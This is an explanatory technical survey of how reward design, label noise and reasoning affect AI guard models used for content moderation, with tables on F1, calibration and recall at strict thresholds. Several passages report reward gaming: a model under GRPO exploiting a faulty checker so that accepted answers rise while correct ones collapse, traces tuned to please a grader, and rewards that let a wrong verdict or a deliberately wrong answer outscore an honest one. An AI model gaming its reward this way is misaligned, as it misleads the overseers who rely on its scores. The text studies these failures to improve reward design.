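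When Liu and colleagues at Meta rewarded a model for matching the label, its performance soon stopped improving and its reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. By the end, it wrote an almost empty explanation followed by "true" or "false".

A label-matching reward does not depend on length, so the shrinkage must have another cause. One likely cause is that the standard GRPO formula averages each rollout's contribution over its tokens, which gives every token in a correct 50-token answer five times the weight of a token in a correct 250-token answer. Liu and colleagues normalised over whole sequences to reduce this bias. A second cause may be that the model often knew the verdict already, so the trace did not increase the reward and training did not favour keeping it.

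Short reasoning is not a failure in itself. Zhu and colleagues reward brevity in GuardReasoner-Omni, but only when the verdicts are right, so the model can still write more on cases it hasn't solved. At Meta, adding a reward for reaching a target length raised F1 on Task 1 from 0.47 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but left Qwen3-8B at 0.49. The lost reasoning may therefore have mattered only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

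SFT can also suppress reasoning. Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained two models of about four billion parameters to decide, policy by policy, whether to reason before the verdict:

| | Gemma4-E4B, F1 | Policies reasoned about | Nemotron-Nano-4B, F1 | Policies reasoned about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.8 | 21.9% | 26.8 | 56.2% |
| After SFT | 76.5 | 0.4% | 46.3 | 0% |
| After GRPO | 80.1 | 31.8% | 64.5 | 36.3% |

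The SFT examples for this mode included reasoning only for difficult policies, roughly one in seven, and the models apparently learned the more common pattern of skipping it. GRPO restored the reasoning and raised F1 by 3.6 and 18.2 points, far more than the one point typical of other projects. Because the SFT models had almost stopped reasoning in this mode, these gains combine the effect of reinforcement learning with the effect of reasoning.

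The result also depended on the reward, in which Kazemi Rad and colleagues normally compare the verdict with and without reasoning. When they removed that comparison, GRPO pushed the Gemma model to the opposite extreme, and within about 60 steps it was reasoning about nearly every policy.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Liu and colleagues' remedy was a reward with four equally weighted parts:

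R = ¼ (accuracy + format + length + rubric).

The accuracy part of the reward depends on whether the answer matches the label, and the format part on whether the trace and answer appear in the right structure. The length part favours traces within a target range. For the rubric part, a grader, usually a language model, scores the reasoning against questions written for the task, such as whether the trace correctly compares two profile pictures.

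These are the F1 scores on Task 1, with confidence intervals in brackets:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| With length added | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| With length and rubric added | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The intervals for the first and last rows overlap for both models, but the difference could still be real. If these are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the gains are about 1.8 and 2.0 standard errors, which is borderline. Chance is less likely because both models improved, by 12 and 13 points, though gains on two separate test sets would be stronger evidence. On Task 3, where people supplied the rubric labels, the rubric raised the area under the precision-recall curve by four points.

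Yang and colleagues at Kuaishou found a similar pattern when they trained BLM-Guard on advertisements. They had GPT-4o rate the guard model's reasoning from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning with a label-matching reward raised the rating only from 0.776 to 0.781, while adding a reward from a critic model raised it to 0.845. The critic's reward was based on much the same qualities as GPT-4o's rating, so some of that rise may come from training the model to meet the grader's criteria.

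Adding the parts together creates a new weakness, because a wrong verdict can outscore a correct one. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.25. A rollout with the wrong verdict but a good format, a suitable length and a persuasive trace could score 0.75. A correct verdict with a trace too short to satisfy the length or rubric parts would score 0.50. The reward now depends on the judge detecting that the persuasive trace misapplies the policy, as a good judge should.

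Kazemi Rad and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the reward for a correct verdict by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, set by a judge that grades the trace from 1 to 5. If the verdict is wrong, poor reasoning increases the penalty, but good reasoning can't reduce it. They also cap the multiplier at 1 when the model would have been right without reasoning. Otherwise a highly graded but unnecessary trace could earn 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, more than the 1.0 for correctly skipping the trace. Adding the judge raised F1 from 78.1 to 80.0. It also raised the share of policies the model reasoned about from 25% to 37%, which may account for some of the F1 gain.

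### The cost and bias of a judge

Comparing two labels takes almost no compute, whereas a judge has to read every trace. One pass through Meta's Task 1 data, with 661 examples and 64 rollouts each, would produce 42,304 traces to grade, sometimes on several criteria. Liu and colleagues report that the judge's capacity limited how many rollouts they could use. Kazemi Rad and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to grade models about a thirtieth of its size, and they acknowledge that its preferences in style and content affect the reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) also lists a known bias of AI judges towards their own output.

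A model can quickly learn to exploit such flaws during training. In an experiment outside moderation, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO with a faulty checker. In runs that each sampled only 320 responses, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The problem was easy to trigger because more than half of the starting model's accepted answers were already wrong. A guard model's reward is harder to exploit this completely if it includes a separate check on the verdict, because a wrong label fails that check however well the response is written.

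### Partial credit for the rules broken

A developer can also make the answer harder to guess. Feng and colleagues, whose AdaGuard judges agents' actions, ask for the complete list of broken rules. Let P be the model's list and G the correct one. Their reward uses two measures of overlap:

F(set) = 2 × rules in both lists / (length of P + length of G)

F(seq) = 2 × longest shared sequence / (length of P + length of G).

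The longest shared sequence counts the rules that appear in the same order in both lists, even if other rules come between them. An exact match earns 1. The right rules in the wrong order earn 0.8 + 0.15 × F(seq), and any other valid list earns

R = −0.5 + F(set) + 0.25 × F(seq).

Suppose an agent working under a ten-rule policy broke rules 2, 5 and 9, and the guard model names rules 2 and 5. The lists share two rules, so both measures are 4/5 = 0.8, and the reward is −0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.5. Other answers to the same case would earn:

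| Rules named | Reward |
|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | 1.00 |
| 5, 2, 9 | 0.90 |
| 2, 5, 7 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.13 |
| All ten | 0.08 |
| 7 | −0.50 |
| None | −0.50 |
| Malformed answer | −1.00 |

Inexact answers also lose up to 0.05 if they run past 384 tokens.

A reward for detecting that some rule was broken would score the first six answers as equally correct. This is unfair, and it can also prevent learning under GRPO. If four rollouts name all three rules and four name only rule 2, a detection reward gives all eight the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Under the structured reward, the complete answers get an advantage of +1 and the incomplete ones get −1.

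Feng and colleagues also control how much of each update goes to the verdict. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a long analysis outweighs a short list of rules. They instead assign two-thirds of the weight to the verdict and its surrounding structure and one-third to the analysis, whatever its length.

When the agent broke no rule, the model earns the full 1.0 for reporting no violation, regardless of its analysis, so the reward doesn't discourage lucky guesses on these records. The reward doesn't check the analysis when there is a violation either, although naming three particular rules by luck is much harder than guessing "unsafe". Feng and colleagues didn't test the reward separately from their other changes, so we can't credit the modest improvement in naming complete rule sets to the reward alone.

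### Sensitivity to training settings

Meta's results on Task 1 depended heavily on how much data went into each update. Recall at 90% precision, which rose from 0.18 to 0.81 between effective batch sizes of 128 and 1,024, levelled off at about 0.85 from 2,048. The number of rollouts per post mattered too, though much less on Task 2:

| Rollouts per post | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
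| Task 1 score | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task 2 score | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Larger batches may help by averaging out lucky guesses. Averaging over eight times as many independent samples cuts random error by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, which may be enough to reveal the advantage of sound reasoning. Larger batches also use more data for the same number of updates, so some of the improvement could come from the extra data. The drop from 0.65 to 0.55 between 64 and 128 rollouts suggests that results vary a good deal between runs.

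Large batches don't necessarily require many GPUs, because the program can add up gradients over several passes before each update. The effective batch size is the number of samples per GPU times the number of GPUs times the number of passes, so eight GPUs with eight samples each reach 1,024 in 16 passes. The compute needed for rollouts is harder to reduce, especially when a judge has to grade them.

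When RL started without SFT, the model increasingly ignored its instructions and wrote unstructured or off-topic text. Running SFT first prevented this, but the tidier traces it produced misstated the policy more often.

The swing from 0.18 to 0.81 is much larger than the gain of about one F1 point that reinforcement learning usually adds after reasoning SFT, although the two measures differ. A failed GRPO run may therefore have failed more because of its batch size than because of the method. Similar caution applies when a team compares a carefully tuned GRPO model with an SFT model trained once with default settings.

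### What SFT copies from its data

SFT avoids lucky rewards because it never samples a verdict, but it trains the model to copy whatever the data contains. A wrong label can do more damage when it comes with a reasoning trace. If a teacher model is given the "safe" label for the cinnamon cure and must explain it, it will argue that the cure is harmless. Reasoning SFT then trains the guard model to reproduce every token of that argument. With the same wrong label, reinforcement learning would discourage objections to the cure but wouldn't supply an argument for it.

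Labels can also reflect surface cues. *Protect* (2025), a guard project for companies, reports that many public safety datasets have noisy labels based on keywords. A model can match such labels by learning the keywords, and both SFT and RL encourage this. In BLM-Guard's SFT stage, part of the loss also pushes the reasoning towards words taken from the correct label, such as "false marketing", so the model can lower its loss by using the right phrase in a poor argument.

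Protect dealt with keyword labels by using Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason about each example, explain its decision and propose a label. After several rounds of sample checks, Protect allowed text labels to change in both directions. This can correct many crude errors, but it makes Gemini's interpretation of the guidelines the standard for every example the developers didn't check. BLM-Guard similarly learned from traces generated by the much larger InternVL-3-78B.

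RSafe avoids this dependence by using reinforcement learning from labels alone. Meta's four-part reward reintroduces it, because a judge's preferences can shape the reasoning just as a teacher's examples can.

### How wrong labels affect each method

For a classifier that answers directly, a wrong label pulls harder in SFT, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than GRPO does.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, identify another difference. In reinforcement learning, a wrong label can mislead the model only if some rollout matches it. If a mathematics problem is labeled with the wrong answer 417 and the model never writes 417, every rollout fails and the model learns nothing from the example. They call such a label inactive.

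A guard model gets little of this protection because it can easily produce the verdict that a wrong label rewards. If it gives that verdict 5% of the time, at least one of eight rollouts will match the wrong label in 34% of groups. When exactly one does, that rollout receives an advantage of +2.65. At 1%, the share of affected groups falls to 8%, so wrong labels are mainly a risk while the model is still learning the policy and is not yet confident in its verdicts.

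Theory suggests that reinforcement learning can survive a good deal of random error. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in a simplified model of GRPO the direction of learning depends on

J = P(reward | right answer) − P(reward | wrong answer).

Learning succeeds if J is positive and reverses if it is negative. Their experiments on Python programming also showed this reversal when J fell below zero. If there are two possible verdicts and a share e of the labels is flipped at random, J is 1 − 2e. Annotators of the Aegis dataset agreed 74% of the time. If they were choosing between two labels and erred independently, each would be wrong about 15% of the time, and J would be about 0.7.

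According to the model, a reward that noisy slows learning but doesn't change the final result. The slowdown gets worse late in training, when the remaining errors fall in proportion to 1/t instead of the 1/t² expected with clean rewards. Cutting those errors to a tenth then multiplies the total training time by ten, compared with about three for clean rewards.

But this assumes that errors occur independently in each rollout. A mislabelled message has the same wrong label every time, so J is −1 for that message and training steadily teaches the wrong verdict. Correct labels on similar messages can counteract this if the errors are scattered, but not if annotators consistently misread one clause of the policy.

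Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that fixed errors do substantial harm. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in an earlier mathematics dataset were correct, which had made reinforcement learning look more robust than it was. After they removed these, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on wrong answers left it 9 points below a model trained on correct ones, and about level with a model rewarded only for its answer format. Even 10% wrong answers lowered the score by about 1.5 points. With half the answers wrong, five modified algorithms all scored at least 3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data.

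They also examined real annotation errors in a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Of 600 training examples, 372 needed correction. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones.

In the mathematics experiments, training on wrong answers made the models' responses 5% to 24% shorter, so bad labels could contribute to shrinking reasoning in guard models. The wrong answers came from the base model itself, which made them easy to reproduce, and the model trained on them earned 149% more reward than the one trained on correct answers. A developer who lets a model draft moderation labels and then trains the same model on them could also see high reward, even if the labels were wrong.

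The evidence on SFT comes from Krause and Chang's work on advertisements at Google, where models trained on a few hundred expert labels did at least as well as models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced ones. The two datasets also differed in how examples were selected and in class balance, so the result doesn't measure the effect of wrong labels alone. None of these guard projects trained models with both SFT and RL on the same moderation labels with a known share of errors, and the theory doesn't settle which method wrong labels would harm more.

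Yang, Zhu and colleagues propose correcting labels during training by replacing a label with the model's most common answer once that answer has become steadily more frequent and stayed the same over time. This raised average scores in mathematics by 3.6 to 3.9 points. The method is riskier in moderation, where the model's answer may differ from a correct label because the model hasn't learned an exception in the policy. Replacing that label could keep it from learning the exception.

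Meta's disagreement filtering suggests a more cautious use of the same signal. Liu and colleagues suspect that the 76 hard examples, which Qwen3-8B got wrong in every attempt, give noisy rewards. Because there are only two possible verdicts, each example reflects either a consistent mistake by the model or a wrong label. An expert reviewer who labels 300 posts a week could check all 76 in about two days.

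## Whether a moderator's scores can be trusted at a strict threshold

Wrong labels and lucky guesses affect a guard model's verdict, but many operators act on the score behind it. Busy platforms have to set a very high threshold for that score, and a guard model with a good F1 can perform poorly at that threshold.

### Calibration and ranking

A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compute

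ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ of the N verdicts fall in bin m. Suppose a guard model gives 100 verdicts at 95% confidence and gets 85 right, then gives another 100 at 65% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.075.

The Brier score is the average of (q − c)², where q is the probability the model gave to "unsafe" and c is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. For a harmful message, the squared difference is 0.01 if q is 0.9 and 0.81 if q is 0.1. Lower is better for both measures.

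A model can have a good ECE and Brier score and still be useless at a strict threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful. One guard model gives 0.52 to every harmful message and 0.48 to every harmless one. Its ECE is 0.48 and its Brier score is 0.23, both poor, yet a threshold of 0.5 catches all 100 harmful messages without a false alarm. A second model gives every message 0.10. Its ECE is a perfect 0 and its Brier score is only 0.09, but no threshold separates the harmful messages from the harmless ones. Recall at 1% false positives depends only on how well a model ranks harmful messages above harmless ones, so the second model's good calibration doesn't help.

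Temperature scaling, the most common fix for poor calibration, divides the model's logits by a constant T. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities towards 0.5. With two labels, scaling never changes the order of the scores, so it can greatly lower the ECE but doesn't change recall at a 1% false positive rate.

Calibration also depends on the traffic. If a guard model is calibrated on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a message is harmful are 9 to 1. Where only 0.5% of messages are harmful, the odds drop to 9 to 199, so about 4% of messages with that score are harmful, assuming harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before. Antunes and colleagues allow for such a shift in their document classifier by adjusting the log-odds of its "none of these" answer to the rate they expect in production. The shift doesn't change how a guard model's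 scores rank messages, so an operator can still find a good threshold by experiment.

### A message that reviewers dispute

Suppose 70 of 100 reviewers would call a certain message unsafe and the other 30 would call it safe, and each training label comes from one reviewer picked at random. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of q, its expected log loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7. Under reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, the model samples a verdict and can expect

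0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which keeps rising until q = 1.

| Probability of "unsafe" | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.70 |

Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected result by giving the true probability. The 0/1 reward isn't one, and a model that maximises it ends up as certain about the disputed message as about an explicit bomb threat. An operator who wants to flag only the clearest cases then can't tell the two apart by their scores.

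This favours SFT in theory, but guard models trained with SFT have often been miscalibrated. Most datasets record one label per message, and over several passes a model can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of each label. Log loss leads to a score of 0.7 only if the model learns from many similar messages with conflicting labels and doesn't memorise each one.

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve public test sets. These models gave their label without reasoning first. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on replies, for MD-Judge. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but an ECE of 34.9%.

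Correcting the scores after training helped only a little. Temperature scaling, with T chosen on one test set and applied to the others, lowered Llama Guard's ECE on replies from 22.7% to 19.4% but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. The researchers also corrected each model's scores using the score it gives a blank message. On prompts, this lowered Llama Guard 2's ECE from 22.9% to 20.0% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Guard models were therefore overconfident before developers began using GRPO or training them to reason.

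### Recall with and without reasoning

The best evidence on strict thresholds comes from Chegini and colleagues at Apple. They trained their Llama-3-8B by SFT for three passes over GuardReasoner's traces and read the finished model's scores in two ways. In one, the model wrote its reasoning, and the researchers then compared the probabilities it gave to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. In the other, they compared the same two probabilities straight after the message, with no reasoning. These are averages over nine sets of prompts and replies, weighted by size:

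| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 3% false positives | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 46.0% | 62.6% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by nearly four points but cut recall at a 1% false positive rate to about a third. At that threshold, recall was higher without reasoning on all nine test sets. On XSTest, which tests for oversensitivity, reasoning reduced recall from 78.2% to zero.

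The second row makes the accuracy gain less impressive. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was also better without reasoning. The model therefore ranked messages better overall when it answered directly, and part of reasoning's lead in accuracy may come from using 0.5 as the threshold.

For an operator the difference is large. Out of one million messages of which 0.5% are harmful, 5,000 are harmful and 995,000 harmless. At Chegini and colleagues' rates, the model would produce:

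| Setting | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5, with reasoning | 3,845 | 152,235 | 2.5% |
| 1% false positives, with reasoning | 690 | 9,950 | 6.5% |
| 1% false positives, without reasoning | 2,000 | 9,950 | 16.7% |
| 0.1% false positives, with reasoning | 185 | 995 | 15.7% |
| 0.1% false positives, without reasoning | 990 | 995 | 49.9% |

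The default threshold is no use here because it would flag 152,235 harmless messages, as the first row shows. At 1%, switching reasoning off would catch another 1,310 harmful messages with the same number of false alarms. Live traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms at the same threshold, because public test sets contain unusually many harmless messages that look harmful.

Chegini and colleagues trace the loss of recall to the distribution of the scores. With reasoning, most scores fell within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Without it, many scores, including many of the wrong ones, fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Extreme scores reduce recall only when they fail to rank harmful content above safe content, and the reasoning model often scored false alarms as high as correct detections.

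A rough calculation shows that the reasoning model's scores did little to separate harmful from harmless messages among those it flagged. On WildGuard's prompts, the model flagged 88.3% of harmful messages and 7.9% of harmless ones at the default threshold. If the scores of flagged messages were in random order, tightening the threshold to 1% false positives would keep 1/7.9 of the flags of each kind, for a recall of 11.2%. The actual recall was 23.7%. The same model reached 60.2% when scored without reasoning.

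The same arithmetic suggests that reasoning is safe to use when a model wrongly flags only 1% or 2% of harmless items to begin with, because the operator barely has to tighten the threshold. In the related task of checking whether an answer is supported by its source, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrongly flagged 2.4% of good answers about COVID-19. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 70.6% of bad answers with reasoning and 26.6% without.

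To see where the certainty comes from, Chegini and colleagues cut reasoning traces short after each word and read the score. In one example, the probability that a harmless ToxicChat message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued. Averaged over all false alarms, the score climbed steadily towards certainty. Some of that climb is expected because a message counts as a false alarm only if its score ends above 0.5, but this doesn't explain why the scores ended so close to 1.

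Chegini and colleagues trained this model only with SFT, so reasoning can polarise scores without any reinforcement learning. SFT on reasoning traces seems to have made the problem worse. At 1% false positives, the original Llama-3-8B caught 29.5% of harmful items when prompted to reason and 31.8% when it answered directly. After SFT, it caught 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without, widening the gap from about two points to about 26. One explanation is that GPT-4o wrote the training traces to support labels it already had, so few of them ended in doubt.

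The experiment compared two ways of reading the output of one model, which was trained to reason. It didn't test a model trained with SFT on labels alone, which might do better or worse than 40.0%.

### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

The best evidence on reinforcement learning itself comes from outside moderation. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence on a set of competition problems during training. Its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so by the end the model was almost equally confident on all the competition problems.

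Its ECE, computed from token probabilities, nevertheless improved from 0.311 to 0.248 over five mathematics test sets, as accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. A model that is always nearly certain becomes better calibrated by being right more often. Ma and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between confidence and accuracy only in the bins where confidence was higher, and found that it grew from 0.312 to 0.362. (By their published formula this figure could never exceed the ECE, so they probably averaged over those bins alone.) When they asked the model to state its confidence as a number, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363. The worsening was therefore specific to token probabilities, which an operator would normally use as a guard model's score.

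In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with a 0/1 reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Their results on six other sets of questions provide a cleaner test because accuracy hardly changed, going from 53.3% before training to 53.9% after, while the ECE of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 54% to 50%, so the model's confidence no longer distinguished the two.

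Ma and colleagues prove that, without a term to preserve variety, a model earns the highest expected reward only by putting all its probability on correct outputs. Any mixture of correct outputs earns the same reward, although they say the probability must go to a single output. Either way, a guard model's probability for the correct verdict goes to 1, since every correct output ends in that verdict.

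Chegini and colleagues' results may show the same effect in moderation. They prompted QwQ-32B, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning, to judge the nine safety sets without further training. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 8.1% of harmful items with reasoning and 31.7% without. A model of the same size that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces by SFT caught 22.3% with reasoning and 39.9% without. Reinforcement learning may account for QwQ-32B's wider gap, but the two models also learned from different data.

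Liu and colleagues found that the scores from Meta's moderators clustered near 0 and 1, which hurt recall at 90% precision. They attribute this to the reasoning trace, which usually states the conclusion before the model writes its verdict. They don't compare the scores before and after reinforcement learning, so the clustering could come from the reasoning alone, as it apparently did in Chegini and colleagues' model.

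### Averaging, second decisions and combined scores

If the trace settles the verdict, the model's real uncertainty lies in which trace it happens to write. Suppose it argues that the disputed message is unsafe in 70% of its traces and safe in the rest, and is 99% sure of itself each time. Any single trace gives a score of 0.99 or 0.01. The average over many traces is

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.70,

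which matches the reviewers. Meta's team tried this on Task 2, taking as their baseline a single trace made of the most probable words. These are the gains in recall at 90% precision:

| Traces averaged | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Averaging moved some scores away from the extremes, as intended. But a single randomly sampled trace already gained 0.03, so averaging added at most 0.02 and required at least four times as much computation per verdict. Averaging can recover uncertainty only if the traces disagree, and on the same task, reinforcement learning made Meta's model so consistent that 32 votes were hardly better than one.

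Meta's other remedy worked far better and requires only a few extra words. After its reasoning, the model gives a first decision, answers some factual questions about the content, such as whether it contains a web link, and then gives a final decision, whose score the operator uses. On Task 3, this raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59 and the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.77 to 0.89.

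It isn't clear why this helps so much, since the last decision follows the same trace as the first and might be expected to be at least as certain. Perhaps the first decision mostly repeats the trace's conclusion, while the factual answers lead the model to weigh the content again. The result comes from one task and a volatile measure, but the whole curve improved, which makes a fluke less likely. Other guard developers could test the method easily, since it changes the output format and doesn't require a new kind of reward.

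Chegini and colleagues took the plain average of the scores with and without reasoning. It worked well for checking answers against sources. On the COVID-19 questions, QwQ-32B's combined score caught 79.2% of bad answers at 1% false positives, more than either score alone. The benefit was smaller for safety, where they tested it on five prompted models:

| Recall at 1% false positives | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Combined |
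|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama 8B | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

The combined score beat the direct score by about a point at best and was three points worse for the largest model. It is useful because it keeps the accuracy of reasoning and most of the direct score's recall. For Qwen 14B, accuracy was 81.9% with reasoning, 79.4% without it and 81.8% with the combined score. An operator who acts only on the strictest flags could skip the reasoning to save compute.

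They also told the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, but the model still did better overall when it answered directly.

### Rewards that include confidence

These remedies all take the trained model as it is. Damani and colleagues changed the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning and answer, then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

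R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence.

Suppose the model has a 0.7 chance of being right. If it states 0.7, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 and a wrong one −0.49, so it can expect

0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × (−0.49) = 0.49.

If a model that is right 70% of the time states a confidence of 1, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so its expected reward is 0.40. With a plain 0/1 reward, the expected reward is 0.70 whatever confidence the model states, so it gains nothing by reporting lower confidence.

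A model rewarded for calibration as well as correctness still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If it has a chance p of being right and states a confidence of exactly p, its expected reward is p², which grows with p. A deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated, but its reward is 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the model does best with the likeliest answer under any proper scoring rule with a bounded penalty.

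Replacing the Brier term with log loss, which has no upper bound, can favor wrong answers. A model with an even chance of being right can expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state a confidence of 0, which scores 0. This is a danger in mathematics, where it is easy to write an answer that is certain to be wrong. A guard model has only two verdicts, so it can't be sure that one is wrong without knowing that the other is right. Log loss would therefore be less of a problem for a guard model, provided it has to give a valid verdict.

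For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed necessary paragraphs from some of the questions so that the model couldn't always know the answer. They also tested a method that takes less compute, which uses ordinary supervised learning to train a second model to predict whether the first model's answer is right. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

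| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA ranking | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0/1 reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03 and lost less than a point of accuracy. The separate model came close on familiar questions but requires running two large models. In a second experiment, on mathematics, both methods reached an ECE of 0.10, and the separate model ranked answers better (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR's advantage was mainly on unfamiliar questions, where its ECE was still poor at 0.21.

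Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than from reasoning about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip that reasoning, its answers shrank from 249 tokens to 113, and its ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, their RLCR model solved 32.8% of problems, compared with 40.0% for plain GRPO under the same kind of prompt. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the parameter updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Their method, DCPO, computes two advantages and applies one only to the reasoning and answer and the other only to the stated confidence. It averaged 60.8% accuracy over the five mathematics sets, matching GRPO,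 with an ECE of 0.128.

DCPO also uses the group of rollouts to measure difficulty. If six of eight rollouts are correct, the group's accuracy is 0.75, and the target for each rollout's confidence mixes that figure with the rollout's own result. With equal weights, the target is 0.875 for a correct rollout and 0.375 for a wrong one. The reward falls with the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target. This reward is not a proper scoring rule, and a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would earn the most by always stating 0.875, which is higher than its accuracy of 0.75. Using the group's accuracy alone as the target removes this bias, but it gave a worse ECE, 0.209, in Ma and colleagues' tests.

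Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep the RLCR reward and ask the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is wrong, confidence in the reasoning costs reward. When the answer is right, the model loses reward for any gap between the two numbers. They trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects as well:

| Model and reward | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, ECE | Other subjects, accuracy | Other subjects, ECE |
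|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0/1 reward | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, 0/1 reward | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

The largest improvement comes from replacing a 0/1 reward with any reward that includes a Brier term. RL-ARC improves on RLCR by a few hundredths and recovers most of the lost accuracy.

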